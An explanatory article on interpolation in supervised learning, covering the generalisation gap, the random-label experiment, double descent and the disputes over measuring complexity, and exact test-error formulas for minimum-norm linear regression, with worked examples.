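# Zero training error and poor test error: interpolation and the generalisation gap in supervised learning

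## Fitting the training data exactly: definitions and the random-label experiment

In supervised learning, a program receives example inputs, each paired with its correct output, called a label, and produces a rule for predicting the labels of new inputs. The inputs may be photographs and the labels the names of the objects in them, or the inputs may be weather records and the labels crop yields. The program picks its rule from a large family of candidates, such as all linear functions or all settings of the weights in a neural network, by making the predictions on the examples as accurate as it can. The goal is accuracy on new inputs, which accuracy on the examples does not guarantee.

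An interpolator is a fitted model that reproduces every training label exactly, including any noise in the labels. Statisticians traditionally took an exact fit to noisy data as a sign that a model would predict poorly, yet many neural networks fit their training data exactly and predict well. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021) surveys the theory prompted by this observation, most of it from 2018 onwards. The survey mostly leaves out large language models, because developers often train these on each text only once or a few times, and the training loss need not come near zero.

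### Training error, test error and the gap between them

The training set has n examples drawn independently from the same distribution. A loss function assigns a non-negative penalty to each prediction. In regression, where labels are numbers, the usual choice is the squared difference between prediction and label. In classification, the simplest choice is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. The training error is the average loss on the n examples, and the test error is the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. That distribution is unknown in practice, so researchers estimate the test error on examples held out of training.

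Labels may contain label noise, the part of a label that does not depend on the input. Because of this noise, even the best possible predictor has some test error, called the irreducible error. In regression with noise variance σ², the irreducible error is σ². A model's excess error is its test error minus the irreducible error, and its generalisation gap is its test error minus its training error.

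A small example puts numbers to these terms. An agronomist wants to predict wheat yield, in tonnes per hectare above or below the average, from rainfall, temperature and soil nitrogen. The three features are uncorrelated, and the agronomist measures each in standard deviations from its mean. The true relation, which the agronomist does not know, is

yield = 2 × rainfall + 1 × temperature + 1 × nitrogen + noise,

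where the noise is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, so that σ² = 0.25. The training set has two farms. The first had rainfall one standard deviation above the mean, was average in everything else, and drew noise of +0.5, for a yield of 2.5. The second was average except for a temperature one standard deviation above the mean, and drew noise of −0.5, for a yield of 0.5. A linear rule with coefficients (2.5, 0.5, 0) matches both farms, so its training error is zero. On a fresh farm it does less well. With uncorrelated features of unit variance, the squared mistakes in the coefficients simply add up, giving an excess error of 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5. Adding σ² gives a test error of 1.75, and since the training error is zero the gap is 1.75 too.

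For any interpolator, the gap equals the test error. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) conclude in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that when labels are noisy, an interpolator's gap can never fall below the irreducible error, however much training data there is. A wide gap is therefore weak evidence against an interpolator, and the excess error is a better guide to its quality. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) use "generalisation error" to mean the gap in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, whereas Dar and colleagues use it to mean the test error.

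### Zero loss and zero classification error

With squared loss, zero training error means that every prediction equals its label, which finite coefficients can achieve. In classification, the number of wrong answers changes in jumps as the weights change, which makes it hard to minimise directly. Programs therefore minimise a smooth substitute, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class.

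For two classes with labels y = ±1 and a linear score wᵀx, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−u)), where u = y·wᵀx is positive when the classification is right. The loss is 0.31 at u = 1, 0.0067 at u = 5 and 0.000045 at u = 10, but it never reaches zero. If some w classifies every training example correctly (the data are then separable), multiplying w by a large constant lowers the loss and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, leaves the classifier unchanged, so no finite w minimises the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that over t steps of gradient descent on such data, the loss shrinks roughly as 1/t, while the length of w grows only as log t.

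They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. After 50 passes through the training images, the network misclassified 4% of them, with a cross-entropy of 0.1. After 2,000 passes it misclassified none, and its cross-entropy was 0.0001. By 4,000 passes the cross-entropy had reached 0.00003 and was still falling. On held-out images, the classification error fell from 12.4% to 8.9% between pass 50 and pass 4,000, while the cross-entropy rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Larger weights make the network more confident on all images, including those it still gets wrong. The gap between training and held-out cross-entropy therefore nearly tripled even as the classifier improved. For classifiers, "interpolator" refers to a model with zero classification error on the training set, and the loss need only be small.

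### When linear regression can fit exactly

In linear regression, the full set of exact fits is easy to write down. Let X be the n × p matrix with one row per training example and one column per feature, and let y be the vector of labels. An exact fit is a coefficient vector b with Xb = y, a system of n equations in p unknowns.

If p is less than n, there are more equations than unknowns, and noisy labels generally make the equations inconsistent. If p is at least n and X has rank n, meaning that no training input is a linear combination of the others, the system has a solution for every possible y, even a list of random numbers. Dar and colleagues note that the rank condition holds with probability one when p ≥ n and the features come from a non-degenerate Gaussian distribution. The interpolation threshold is the model size at which an exact fit first becomes possible, here p = n. Test error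 often peaks there. Larger models are overparameterised, with γ = p/n above 1.

At p = n the solution is unique. When p > n, adding any vector v with Xv = 0 to a solution gives another solution. These vectors form a space of dimension p − n, so the solutions form an affine space of the same dimension (a flat set that need not pass through the origin). With two farms and three features, this space is a line, and the rule (2.5, 0.5, c) fits the training data for every c. The test error, including σ², is 0.75 + (c − 1)², which is 0.75 at c = 1, 1.75 at c = 0 and 81.75 at c = 10. All these rules fit the training data equally well, so any preference among them has to come from the fitting procedure.

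One common preference is for the shortest coefficient vector. This is the minimum-norm interpolator,

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Multiplying β̂ by X gives y, so β̂ is a solution. Every solution has the form β̂ + v, where Xv = 0. Any such v is perpendicular to every row of X, and β̂ is a combination of those rows, so β̂ and v are perpendicular. By Pythagoras, the squared length of β̂ + v is the squared length of β̂ plus that of v, so no solution is shorter than β̂. On the farm data, the minimum-norm interpolator is (2.5, 0.5, 0).

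Gradient descent finds this solution without any instruction to look for a short one. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the short proof. Start from b = 0 and repeat the update

b ← b + t·Xᵀ(y − Xb),

with a positive step size t no larger than the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX. Each update adds a combination of the rows of X, so b never leaves the space those rows span. The step size ensures convergence to a least-squares solution, and only one such solution lies in that space, the minimum-norm one. The starting point matters. On the farm data no update ever changes the nitrogen coefficient, because neither farm departed from average nitrogen. Starting that coefficient at 10 would leave it at 10, and the procedure would end at the exact fit with test error 81.75.

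Ridge regression reaches the same interpolator from another direction. It minimises

(1/n)·‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²,

where the penalty λ > 0 discourages long coefficient vectors. As λ goes to zero the ridge solution tends to the minimum-norm interpolator, hence the alternative name "ridgeless" regression. With λ = 0.1 the farm coefficients shrink to about (2.08, 0.42, 0). The training error rises to 0.09 and the test error, σ² included, falls from 1.75 to 1.60. Had the two noise terms come with opposite signs, the same penalty would have raised the test error to about 1.88.

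The null predictor, which ignores the data and always predicts zero, is also useful as a standard of failure. When the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance, its excess error is r², the squared length of the true coefficient vector β. The ratio r²/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). In the farm example, r² = 6 and the SNR is 24, so the minimum-norm fit, with an excess error of 1.5, does much better than the null predictor.

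A small coefficient norm does not guarantee accuracy, though. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST handwritten digits exactly with a kernel method, which amounts to minimum-norm linear regression on a very large set of implicit features, and got a test error of 1.2%. When they first applied a wavelet transform to the images, the test error halved to 0.6%, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. Norms can be used to rank exact fits within one set of features, but the ranking can be wrong when the fits use different features.

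### The random-label experiment

The same paper is much better known for an experiment on neural networks. The idea that large networks can fit their training data exactly and still predict well was not entirely new. Sterkenburg and colleagues point to 2015 work by Neyshabur and colleagues, in which test error kept falling as networks grew past the size needed for zero training error. Zhang and colleagues tested how much networks can fit by training them on data with no pattern to learn.

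Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained each network once on the true labels and once on a copy of the data in which they replaced every training label with a random class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "airplane", an example given in the 2021 reprint, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. Each image kept the same random label throughout training. They used the same architecture and optimiser settings for both runs.

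For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They trained small versions of two convolutional designs, Inception and AlexNet, and fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. Each network had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, or about 24 to 35 per training image. For ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, they used the larger Inception V3. The table gives error rates in per cent for their runs without explicit regularisation, meaning techniques added to discourage overfitting.

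| Network and dataset | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 14.25 | 0 | 90.22 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 23.93 | 0.18 | 90.14 |
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 47.61 | 0 | 89.52 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 49.49 | 0.66 | 89.39 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 0.47 | 40.20 | 4.80 | 99.89 |

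Guessing gives a test error of 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on ImageNet, so every network in the right-hand column performed at chance. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks fitted their random labels perfectly and two very nearly did. The ImageNet network missed 4.8% of its random labels, so it did not strictly interpolate them. Zhang and colleagues had kept the settings chosen for true labels, and thought some tuning would probably bring that error to zero.

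Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. The networks reached zero training error on CIFAR-10 even when the experimenters replaced the images with random pixels. The networks also did so at every intermediate level of label corruption, though test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes that we may learn nothing about generalisation from a proof that an optimisation method converges, since the method converges just as well when there is nothing to generalise.

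A theorem in the original paper shows that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any n labels on n distinct inputs of dimension d. The construction projects the inputs onto a line, chosen so that no two land on the same spot, and sorts them along it. It then places the threshold of one hidden unit just before each input. The first input activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on, so one can solve for the output weights one at a time. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, the construction needs about 102,000 weights, around a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network. The theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist, so the evidence that ordinary training finds an exact fit comes from the experiment.

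Training error alone cannot indicate test error, since the small Inception network had zero training error in both runs but a test error of 14% in one and 90% in the other. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, write that training performance may reveal "nothing at all" about performance on unseen examples. An explanation of the 14% test error that refers only to the architecture, its size or the training algorithm would apply equally to the run with 90%. This rules out several traditional measures of complexity as explanations. Rademacher complexity, for instance, measures how well a family of models can match random ±1 labels. If the family matches them perfectly, the resulting bound on the gap between training and test error is trivial.

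Explicit regularisation does not explain why these networks generalise either. On true labels, the small Inception network had a test error of 10.95% with random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on squared weights, as in ridge regression), and 14.25% without these regularisers. On ImageNet the difference was much larger, 22% against 40%, but 40% is still far below the error from random guessing.

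Later discussion has sometimes been unclear about the experiment's limits. It does not refute statistical learning theory. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the classical theorems give a guarantee for model families of limited capacity on every data distribution, and leave open whether a richer family succeeds on some particular distribution. The experiment also does not explain why the networks did well on true labels, or establish that they memorised those labels in the way they must have memorised the random ones.

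The random-label experiment also provides little evidence about whether fitting noise does harm. The true CIFAR-10 labels contain few mistakes, so the runs on them had little noise to fit. In the random-label runs, the labels were pure noise. If new labels are random in the same way, the trained network and the best possible predictor are both wrong 90% of the time, so the generalisation gap is 90 percentage points but the excess error is zero. Fitting the noise could not reduce accuracy because there was no signal to learn. Testing whether it does harm requires labels that mix signal with noise.

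### Three sources of test error in an exact fit

Linear regression allows an exact accounting for such a mixture. Write the labels as y = Xβ + ε, where ε is the vector of noise terms in the training labels. Because the minimum-norm formula is linear in y, the fit splits into a fit to the signal and a fit to the noise, and its distance from the truth is

β̂ − β = −Πβ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε,

where Πβ is the part of β perpendicular to every training input. With uncorrelated features of unit variance, and after averaging over the label noise with the training inputs held fixed, the test error is

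σ² + E‖Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε‖² + ‖Πβ‖².

The first term is the noise in the fresh label, which no predictor can avoid. The second is noise in the training labels that the exact fit carries into its predictions. The third is signal that the sample did not determine, because no training input pointed in that direction. In the farm example the terms are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The third term, the missing nitrogen effect, is the largest and would remain even if both yields had been free of noise.

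Hastie and colleagues call the second term variance and the third bias, and define "risk" as the sum of these two, without σ². Dar and colleagues include σ² in test error. They also average over the training inputs when they define bias and variance, which moves some of the undetermined signal into the variance. Defining them with fixed inputs keeps the two sources of error separate. The sum takes this form only for squared loss. In classification, either kind of error can be fairly large without changing any predicted class.

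The second and third terms sum to the excess error. When a model fits noise exactly, the overfitting is usually called benign if the excess error goes to zero as n grows, tempered if it converges to a positive constant, and catastrophic if it grows without limit or, in classification, if the test error converges to chance level.

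## What the gap between training and test error consists of

An interpolator has zero training error, so its gap equals its test error. Even an ideal interpolator would have a gap of σ², the variance of the label noise. It would match the best possible predictor everywhere except at the training inputs, where it would return the noisy labels. With continuous inputs, a fresh example almost never coincides with a training input, so the interpolator's test error would equal the best predictor's.

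A useless rule can have no gap. The null predictor does not use the labels, so its average training error over repeated samples equals its test error. In the farm example, ranking by gap would therefore place it above the minimum-norm fit, although its excess error is four times as large. Excess error is the fairer measure because it subtracts the same σ² from every rule's test error, whereas the gap subtracts a training error that depends on how much noise the rule has fitted.

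### New labels at the same inputs

A simpler version of the gap has an exact formula. In this version, the new examples have the same inputs as the training examples, and only the label noise is new. For instance, the agronomist might return to the same two farms in a year with identical rainfall, temperature and nitrogen. In *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) call the error in this setting "fixed-X" and the ordinary test error, on freshly drawn inputs, "random-X".

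Let f be the true relation, so that yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, and let ŷᵢ be the fitted value at xᵢ. A new label at the same input is yᵢ* = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ*, with fresh noise of the same variance. Averaging over both sets of noise gives

E(yᵢ* − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(f(xᵢ) − ŷᵢ)²

E(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = σ² + E(f(xᵢ) − ŷᵢ)² − 2·Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ).

The first line has no covariance term because the fresh noise had no influence on the fit. The training noise did influence it, and pulled each fitted value towards its own label. Subtracting the second line from the first and averaging over the examples gives

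expected gap at the training inputs = (2/n)·Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ).

Statisticians call this gap the optimism of the training error. Patil and colleagues attribute the formula for it to Bradley Efron's work in the 1980s. The formula holds for any fitting procedure with squared loss.

Dividing the summed covariance by σ² gives the procedure's degrees of freedom, df, and the optimism becomes 2σ²·df/n. For ordinary least squares with p < n, the fitted values are a projection of y onto a p-dimensional space, so the covariances sum to pσ² and df = p. The name makes sense here because p is the number of coefficients. With n = 100, p = 20 and a truly linear relation, the expected training error is 0.8σ² and the expected error on new labels at the same inputs is 1.2σ².

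An interpolator has ŷᵢ = yᵢ, so every covariance is σ² and df = n. Its training error is zero and its error on new labels is 2σ², half from the new noise and half from the old noise that the prediction reproduces. The exact fit to the farm data predicts 2.5 for the first farm, where a new yield is 2.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, so the average squared error is 0.5, which is 2σ². The exact fit with a nitrogen coefficient of 10 does badly on fresh farms but has the same average error of 0.5 on new yields from the old farms.

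Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar prove in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) that, for every loss function, an interpolator's error at the training inputs depends only on the training labels and the new labels drawn there, not on the model. Suppose that each label in a two-class problem is wrong with probability 10%, independently each time it is drawn. Any interpolator then disagrees with 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of new labels at the training inputs, compared with 10% for the best possible classifier.

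### New inputs

The classical theory therefore cannot tell one interpolator from another, though with fresh inputs some do "decidedly better than others", as the online notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) puts it. The difference is easiest to see for methods whose prediction at a point x₀ is a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ wᵢ(x₀)yᵢ, with weights that depend on the inputs alone. The minimum-norm interpolator is one such method. The test error is then

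σ² + σ²·E‖w(x₀)‖² + E(f(x₀) − Σ wᵢ(x₀)f(xᵢ))².

The terms are again irreducible error, variance and squared bias, but f no longer has to be linear. At a training input, an interpolator must give weight 1 to that input's own label and 0 to all others, so ‖w‖² = 1 and the label's noise enters the prediction in full. The weights at a new input don't have this constraint, and if they are 1/k on each of k labels, the variance is only σ²/k. An interpolator can therefore reproduce all the noise at the training inputs and average most of it away everywhere else. Patil and colleagues point out that even when an interpolator's excess error at new inputs goes to zero as n grows, its excess error at the training inputs stays at σ².

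New inputs can also increase the error. For any interpolator, the bias term is zero at the training inputs but usually positive elsewhere, and the weights can be large as well as small.

### Degrees of freedom at new inputs

Patil and colleagues extend degrees of freedom to new inputs by comparing each model with a reference, least squares on d Gaussian features when the true relation is linear in those features. The reference model's expected training error is σ²(1 − d/n) and its test error is σ²(1 + d/(n − d − 1)), so its gap is

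σ²·(d/n + d/(n − d − 1)).

This gap depends neither on the true coefficients nor on the correlations between features, and it rises from zero without limit as d goes from 0 to n − 1. Any other model with a non-negative gap therefore matches exactly one value of d, not necessarily a whole number, and that value is its degrees of freedom. For large n the solution is

d/n ≈ 1 + g/2 − √(1 + g²/4), where g is the model's gap divided by σ².

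An ideal interpolator has g = 1 and thus about 0.38n degrees of freedom. An interpolator with a test error of 2σ² has 0.59n, and one with a test error of 10σ² has 0.90n. Models with the same degrees of freedom can differ in accuracy. The reference model with d = 0.38n has a training error of 0.62σ² and a test error of 1.62σ², while the ideal interpolator has a training error of 0 and a test error of σ².

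Among interpolators of the same data, this measure ranks models by test error, because their training error is zero and the gap equals the test error. A low value therefore only reflects good performance and cannot explain it. In practice, Patil and colleagues first estimate the test error by cross-validation (leaving out some examples at a time and predicting them), subtract the training error, and solve for d. They also need a value for σ², which is at least as hard to estimate as the test error, and suggest using the test error of the best available model.

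They call this version "emergent" and define an "intrinsic" version that avoids much of the circularity. For the latter, they train and test the same procedure on labels that are pure noise, which removes the bias. For an interpolator with label-independent weights, the gap on pure noise is σ²(1 + E‖w(x₀)‖²), so the intrinsic degrees of freedom depend only on the inputs and the procedure. For ridge regression and minimum-norm interpolation, the emergent value is never below the intrinsic one.

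Patil and colleagues' main illustration uses n = 100 examples and a pool of 300 mildly correlated features. The labels are a linear function of the features plus a smaller nonlinear part and noise with σ² = 0.16. They sorted the features by the size of their true coefficients and fitted models to the first p, using least squares up to p = 100 and minimum-norm interpolation beyond that. They averaged the results over 500 simulated datasets. As p rose from 1 to 300, the test error fell, climbed to a peak around p = 100 and fell again, with its lowest value in the overparameterised range. The classical degrees of freedom rose with p up to 100 and then stayed constant. The intrinsic degrees of freedom at new inputs also peaked at the threshold but then declined, so by this measure a fit with 300 coefficients was simpler than one with 110. By the formula above, they could not have fallen below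 about 38, the value for an interpolator that passes no noise to its predictions at new inputs.

A model with more degrees of freedom can predict better than one with fewer. When Patil and colleagues simulated data from a linear model with n = 200 and p = 100, the best-tuned ridge regression predicted better than the best-tuned nearest-neighbour method, even though it had many more emergent degrees of freedom.

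### The dispute over counting parameters

Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and falls again. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal popularised it in 2019 with experiments on neural networks, decision trees, boosting and linear regression, and presented it as an extension of the U-shaped curve in statistics textbooks. Curth and colleagues reran the tree, boosting and linear regression experiments, mainly with 10,000 MNIST digits, and concluded that the horizontal axis was misleading.

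The 2019 tree experiment shows the problem most plainly. Its parameter count is the total number of leaves. A single tree cannot grow further once it fits the data, so the experiment then added parameters by averaging more full-grown trees. The axis measures the depth of one tree up to the peak and the number of trees after it. When Curth and colleagues varied one quantity and held the other fixed, test error was U-shaped or fell steadily as depth increased, and it fell as the number of trees increased. They could move or remove the peak by switching from depth to number of trees earlier. The boosting experiment contained a similar switch, from adding rounds of boosting to averaging several boosted models.

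Curth and colleagues found two ways of adding parameters even in linear regression, too. They prove that the minimum-norm fit with p > n features makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n principal components of those features, the directions in which the training inputs vary most. Up to p = n, each extra feature adds a coefficient to estimate. Beyond that, the number of estimated coefficients stays at n, and extra features only improve the directions. When they fixed the number of components below n and kept adding features, the second descent appeared in models that never interpolated.

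Curth and colleagues propose replacing the raw parameter count with an effective number of parameters, defined as n times the average of ‖w(x)‖² over any chosen set of inputs. It equals p for ordinary least squares at the training inputs and n/k for an average of k nearest neighbours. Past the threshold, its value at test inputs fell in all three experiments, and plotting test error against this value gave a U-shaped curve instead of double descent. Because the calculation needs no test labels, they suggest using it to choose between models that all have zero training error, though they offer only anecdotal evidence, from boosting. Patil and colleagues note that the measure accounts only for variance, not bias.

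Changing the measure of complexity does not change the errors themselves. Someone who adds features to an unpenalised linear regression can still see test error peak at p = n. The dispute is about whether that peak contradicts the textbook account of complexity, and the answer has depended on the measure used. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) objects that some measures rule out double descent by construction, so its absence from a plot that uses them is not evidence of anything. The paper's own measure compares models by the similarity of their features. Under this measure, double descent still appears for random forests and for linear regression on random features, two of the cases where it had disappeared under Curth and colleagues' measure, but not for neural networks on CIFAR data.

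Curth and colleagues left neural networks out of their claim, but Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar later extended the effective parameter count to them in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024). On CIFAR-10, the count at test inputs fell as networks grew past the interpolation threshold, while the count at training inputs kept rising. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues for another explanation, that flat exact fits, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, occupy a greater volume in larger models and are easier for training to find. That explanation relies on an effective dimension computed from the curvature of the training loss. Curth and colleagues had already objected that such a measure does not decrease past p = n in linear regression, and so cannot explain the second descent there.

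Double descent may have only modest practical importance. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it should not be expected under suitable regularisation and generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

### Intuitions that hold only at the training inputs

Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, gives a simpler reason why earlier statisticians did not report double descent: many of them measured error at the training inputs, where it cannot occur. All interpolators have the same error there, so the error curve must be flat beyond the interpolation threshold. In a simulated linear regression with n = 100 and 50 relevant features, the error at new inputs fell twice, while the error at the training inputs followed a U shape and then stayed flat.

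The textbook rule that greater complexity lowers bias and raises variance also does not always hold. Curth tests it on nearest-neighbour averages, where a smaller k means a more complex model. At a training input, the nearest neighbour is the point itself, so k = 1 has no bias. At a new input, the nearest neighbour lies some distance away, and an average over several neighbours on different sides may represent the point better. With 100 training examples and five features, both bias and variance at new inputs fell as k rose from 1 to about 10, an effect unrelated to overparameterisation. An intermediate k predicted best even without label noise.

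The classical worry still applies when a model has to predict at inputs it was trained on. One of Curth's examples is data that record a continuous characteristic only as high or low, so that different people share an input. Another is causal inference methods that reuse a model's predictions on its own training examples. Analysts in that field often split the sample to avoid this, and Curth advises them to continue.

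### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

The excess error at a single sample size does not show whether the damage from noise will disappear with more data. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) therefore classified overfitting as benign, tempered or catastrophic by the limit of a learning procedure's expected test error as the sample size n grows. A procedure here specifies which model to fit at each n, and the model may grow with n. In the table, K is the number of classes, which are assumed to be equally likely for the comparison with chance.

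| Kind of overfitting | Regression: limit of the excess error | Classification: limit of the test error |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | the irreducible error |
| Tempered | a positive, finite constant | above the irreducible error, below 1 − 1/K |
| Catastrophic | infinity | 1 − 1/K, as for random guessing |

When an interpolator's weights w(x₀) don't depend on the labels, overfitting in regression is benign exactly when both E‖w(x₀)‖² and the squared bias go to zero. Least squares with p = n is a standard example of catastrophic overfitting, and there are kernel methods that show benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting.

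Curth writes "benign interpolation" instead of "benign overfitting", which she considers a contradiction because "overfitting" ordinarily implies harm. Mallinar and colleagues also apply their categories to models that do not interpolate. A rule too simple to represent the true relation therefore counts as tempered, although its excess error comes from bias and would remain if the labels had no noise. To isolate the effect of noise, Mallinar and colleagues plot the limiting error against the amount of noise added to the training labels.

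The classification also depends on what else changes as n grows. Mallinar and colleagues keep the distribution fixed, so the number of input dimensions is fixed too. Many proofs of benign overfitting instead let the dimension grow as n grows, often at a faster rate. The same method can therefore be tempered in ten dimensions and benign when the dimension grows faster than n.

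## Linear regression with uncorrelated features: the exact test error

When the features are uncorrelated, the excess error of the minimum-norm interpolator has a short formula in γ = p/n, the noise variance σ² and the squared signal norm r². The derivation below assumes independent standard Gaussian features. It starts from the two sources of excess error, which are the part of the signal outside the span of the training inputs and the effect of fitted label noise on the predictions.

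### The missed signal

The n training inputs span an n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional feature space, and the minimum-norm interpolator lies in that subspace. If the labels had no noise, the interpolator would be the projection of β onto the subspace. The bias is the squared length of the part of β orthogonal to the subspace.

Symmetry gives the average size of that part. Gaussian inputs favour no direction, so the average depends on the length of β but not on where β points. One can therefore replace β by a vector of length r along each of the p coordinate axes in turn and average the results. The squared lengths of the p projections add up to r² times the trace of the projection matrix, which is n, so the average projection has squared length r²n/p. The rest is the bias:

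bias = r²(1 − n/p).

With twice as many features as examples, half of the squared signal lies outside the span of the training inputs. The bias grows with p because this n-dimensional span becomes a smaller share of the feature space.

### The carried noise

The training noise adds the vector Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε to the fitted coefficients. The squared length of this vector is εᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, and its average over independent noise terms of variance σ² is σ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹.

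Each diagonal entry is the squared length of the smallest change in the coefficient vector that raises the prediction at one training input by one unit and leaves the predictions at the others unchanged. This change must be perpendicular to all the other inputs, so its length is 1/D, where D is the distance from the chosen input to the space that the others span. The diagonal entry is therefore 1/D². When an input is almost a linear combination of the others, D is small, and fitting the noise in its label takes a large change in the coefficients.

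The other n − 1 inputs leave p − n + 1 perpendicular directions, so D² is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard Gaussians. The reciprocal of a sum of k such squares has mean 1/(k − 2) when k is above 2, and an infinite mean otherwise. Adding up the n diagonal entries gives

variance = σ²n/(p − n − 1), for p ≥ n + 2.

Below the threshold, least squares has no bias. The same argument, applied to the columns of X instead of its rows, gives a variance of σ²p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) proves these formulas for every finite n and p, and shows that the expected error is infinite for p from n − 1 to n + 1. The farm example, with two examples and three features, falls in this range, so its expected error would be infinite if the inputs were Gaussian.

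### The limiting curve

If n and p grow with γ fixed, the excess error (σ² not included) approaches

σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Hastie and colleagues prove this limit without assuming Gaussian features. Their proof requires independent features with mean zero, unit variance and a finite moment of some order above four. The limit also holds for the test error given a particular set of training inputs, not only for the average over many sets, so a single large dataset should give a test error close to the curve.

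Below the threshold, the fit is not exact, but the training error is already too low. Least squares fits p of the n dimensions of the noise, which leaves a training error of σ²(1 − γ). The test error, including the noise variance σ², is σ²/(1 − γ). Mitra (2019), in *Understanding overfitting peaks in generalization error*, derives both formulas, with each error divided by the variance of the labels. The test error is therefore 1/(1 − γ)² times the training error. At γ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, the training error is 0.5 and the test error is 2. At γ = 0.9, when the model has nine features for every ten examples, they are 0.1 and 10, which differ by a factor of 100.

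The table gives values of the curve for σ² = 1, so r² equals the SNR. Excess errors exclude σ², so the test error is the excess error plus 1.

| γ | Training error | Variance | Excess error, SNR 1 | Excess error, SNR 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 10 | 10.09 | 10.45 |
| 1.81 | 0 | 1.24 | 1.68 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
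| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 4.61 |
| Null predictor | – | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Near the threshold, variance accounts for almost all of the excess error, and signal strength hardly matters. At γ = 1.1, the two SNR columns differ by less than 4%. At larger γ, most of the excess error comes from bias, which contributes 4.5 of the 4.61 total at γ = 10 and SNR 5.

### When predicting zero is better

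The null predictor has an excess error of r². The minimum-norm interpolator recovers r²/γ of the squared signal and picks up σ²/(γ − 1) of noise, so it does better than the null predictor only if

r²/γ > σ²/(γ − 1).

When the SNR is 1 or less, this inequality fails for every γ above 1, so the minimum-norm interpolator predicts worse than the null predictor, which always outputs zero. At γ = 2 and SNR 1, the interpolator's excess error is 1.5 and the null predictor's is 1. When the SNR is above 1, the interpolator predicts better than the null predictor if γ exceeds SNR/(SNR − 1), which is 1.25 at SNR 5. At γ = 2 and SNR 5, the interpolator's excess error is 3.5 and the null predictor's is 5.

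Ordinary least squares can also do worse than the null predictor. It does better only when γ is below SNR/(SNR + 1), which is 0.5 at SNR 1 and about 0.83 at SNR 5. So at SNR 5, the fitted model is worse than the null predictor for any γ between about 0.83 and 1.25.

For an SNR above 1, the curve has a minimum beyond the threshold. Setting the derivative r²/γ² − σ²/(γ − 1)² to zero gives

γ = √SNR/(√SNR − 1),

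where the excess error is σ²(2√SNR − 1). At SNR 5 the minimum lies at γ ≈ 1.81, with an excess error of 3.47. Least squares does better than that at any γ below about 0.78. Hastie and colleagues note that the lowest point of the whole curve is always in the range γ < 1, provided that the model includes every relevant feature.

### Why the error peaks and then falls

The same variance can be written in terms of the eigenvalues μᵢ of XXᵀ/n, which are the non-zero eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix XᵀX/n:

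variance = (σ²/n)·Σ 1/μᵢ.

A small eigenvalue corresponds to a direction in which the training inputs barely vary. The labels still contain the usual amount of noise there, so an exact fit needs a large coefficient to reproduce it. A fresh input has unit variance in every direction, so the large coefficient causes a large error.

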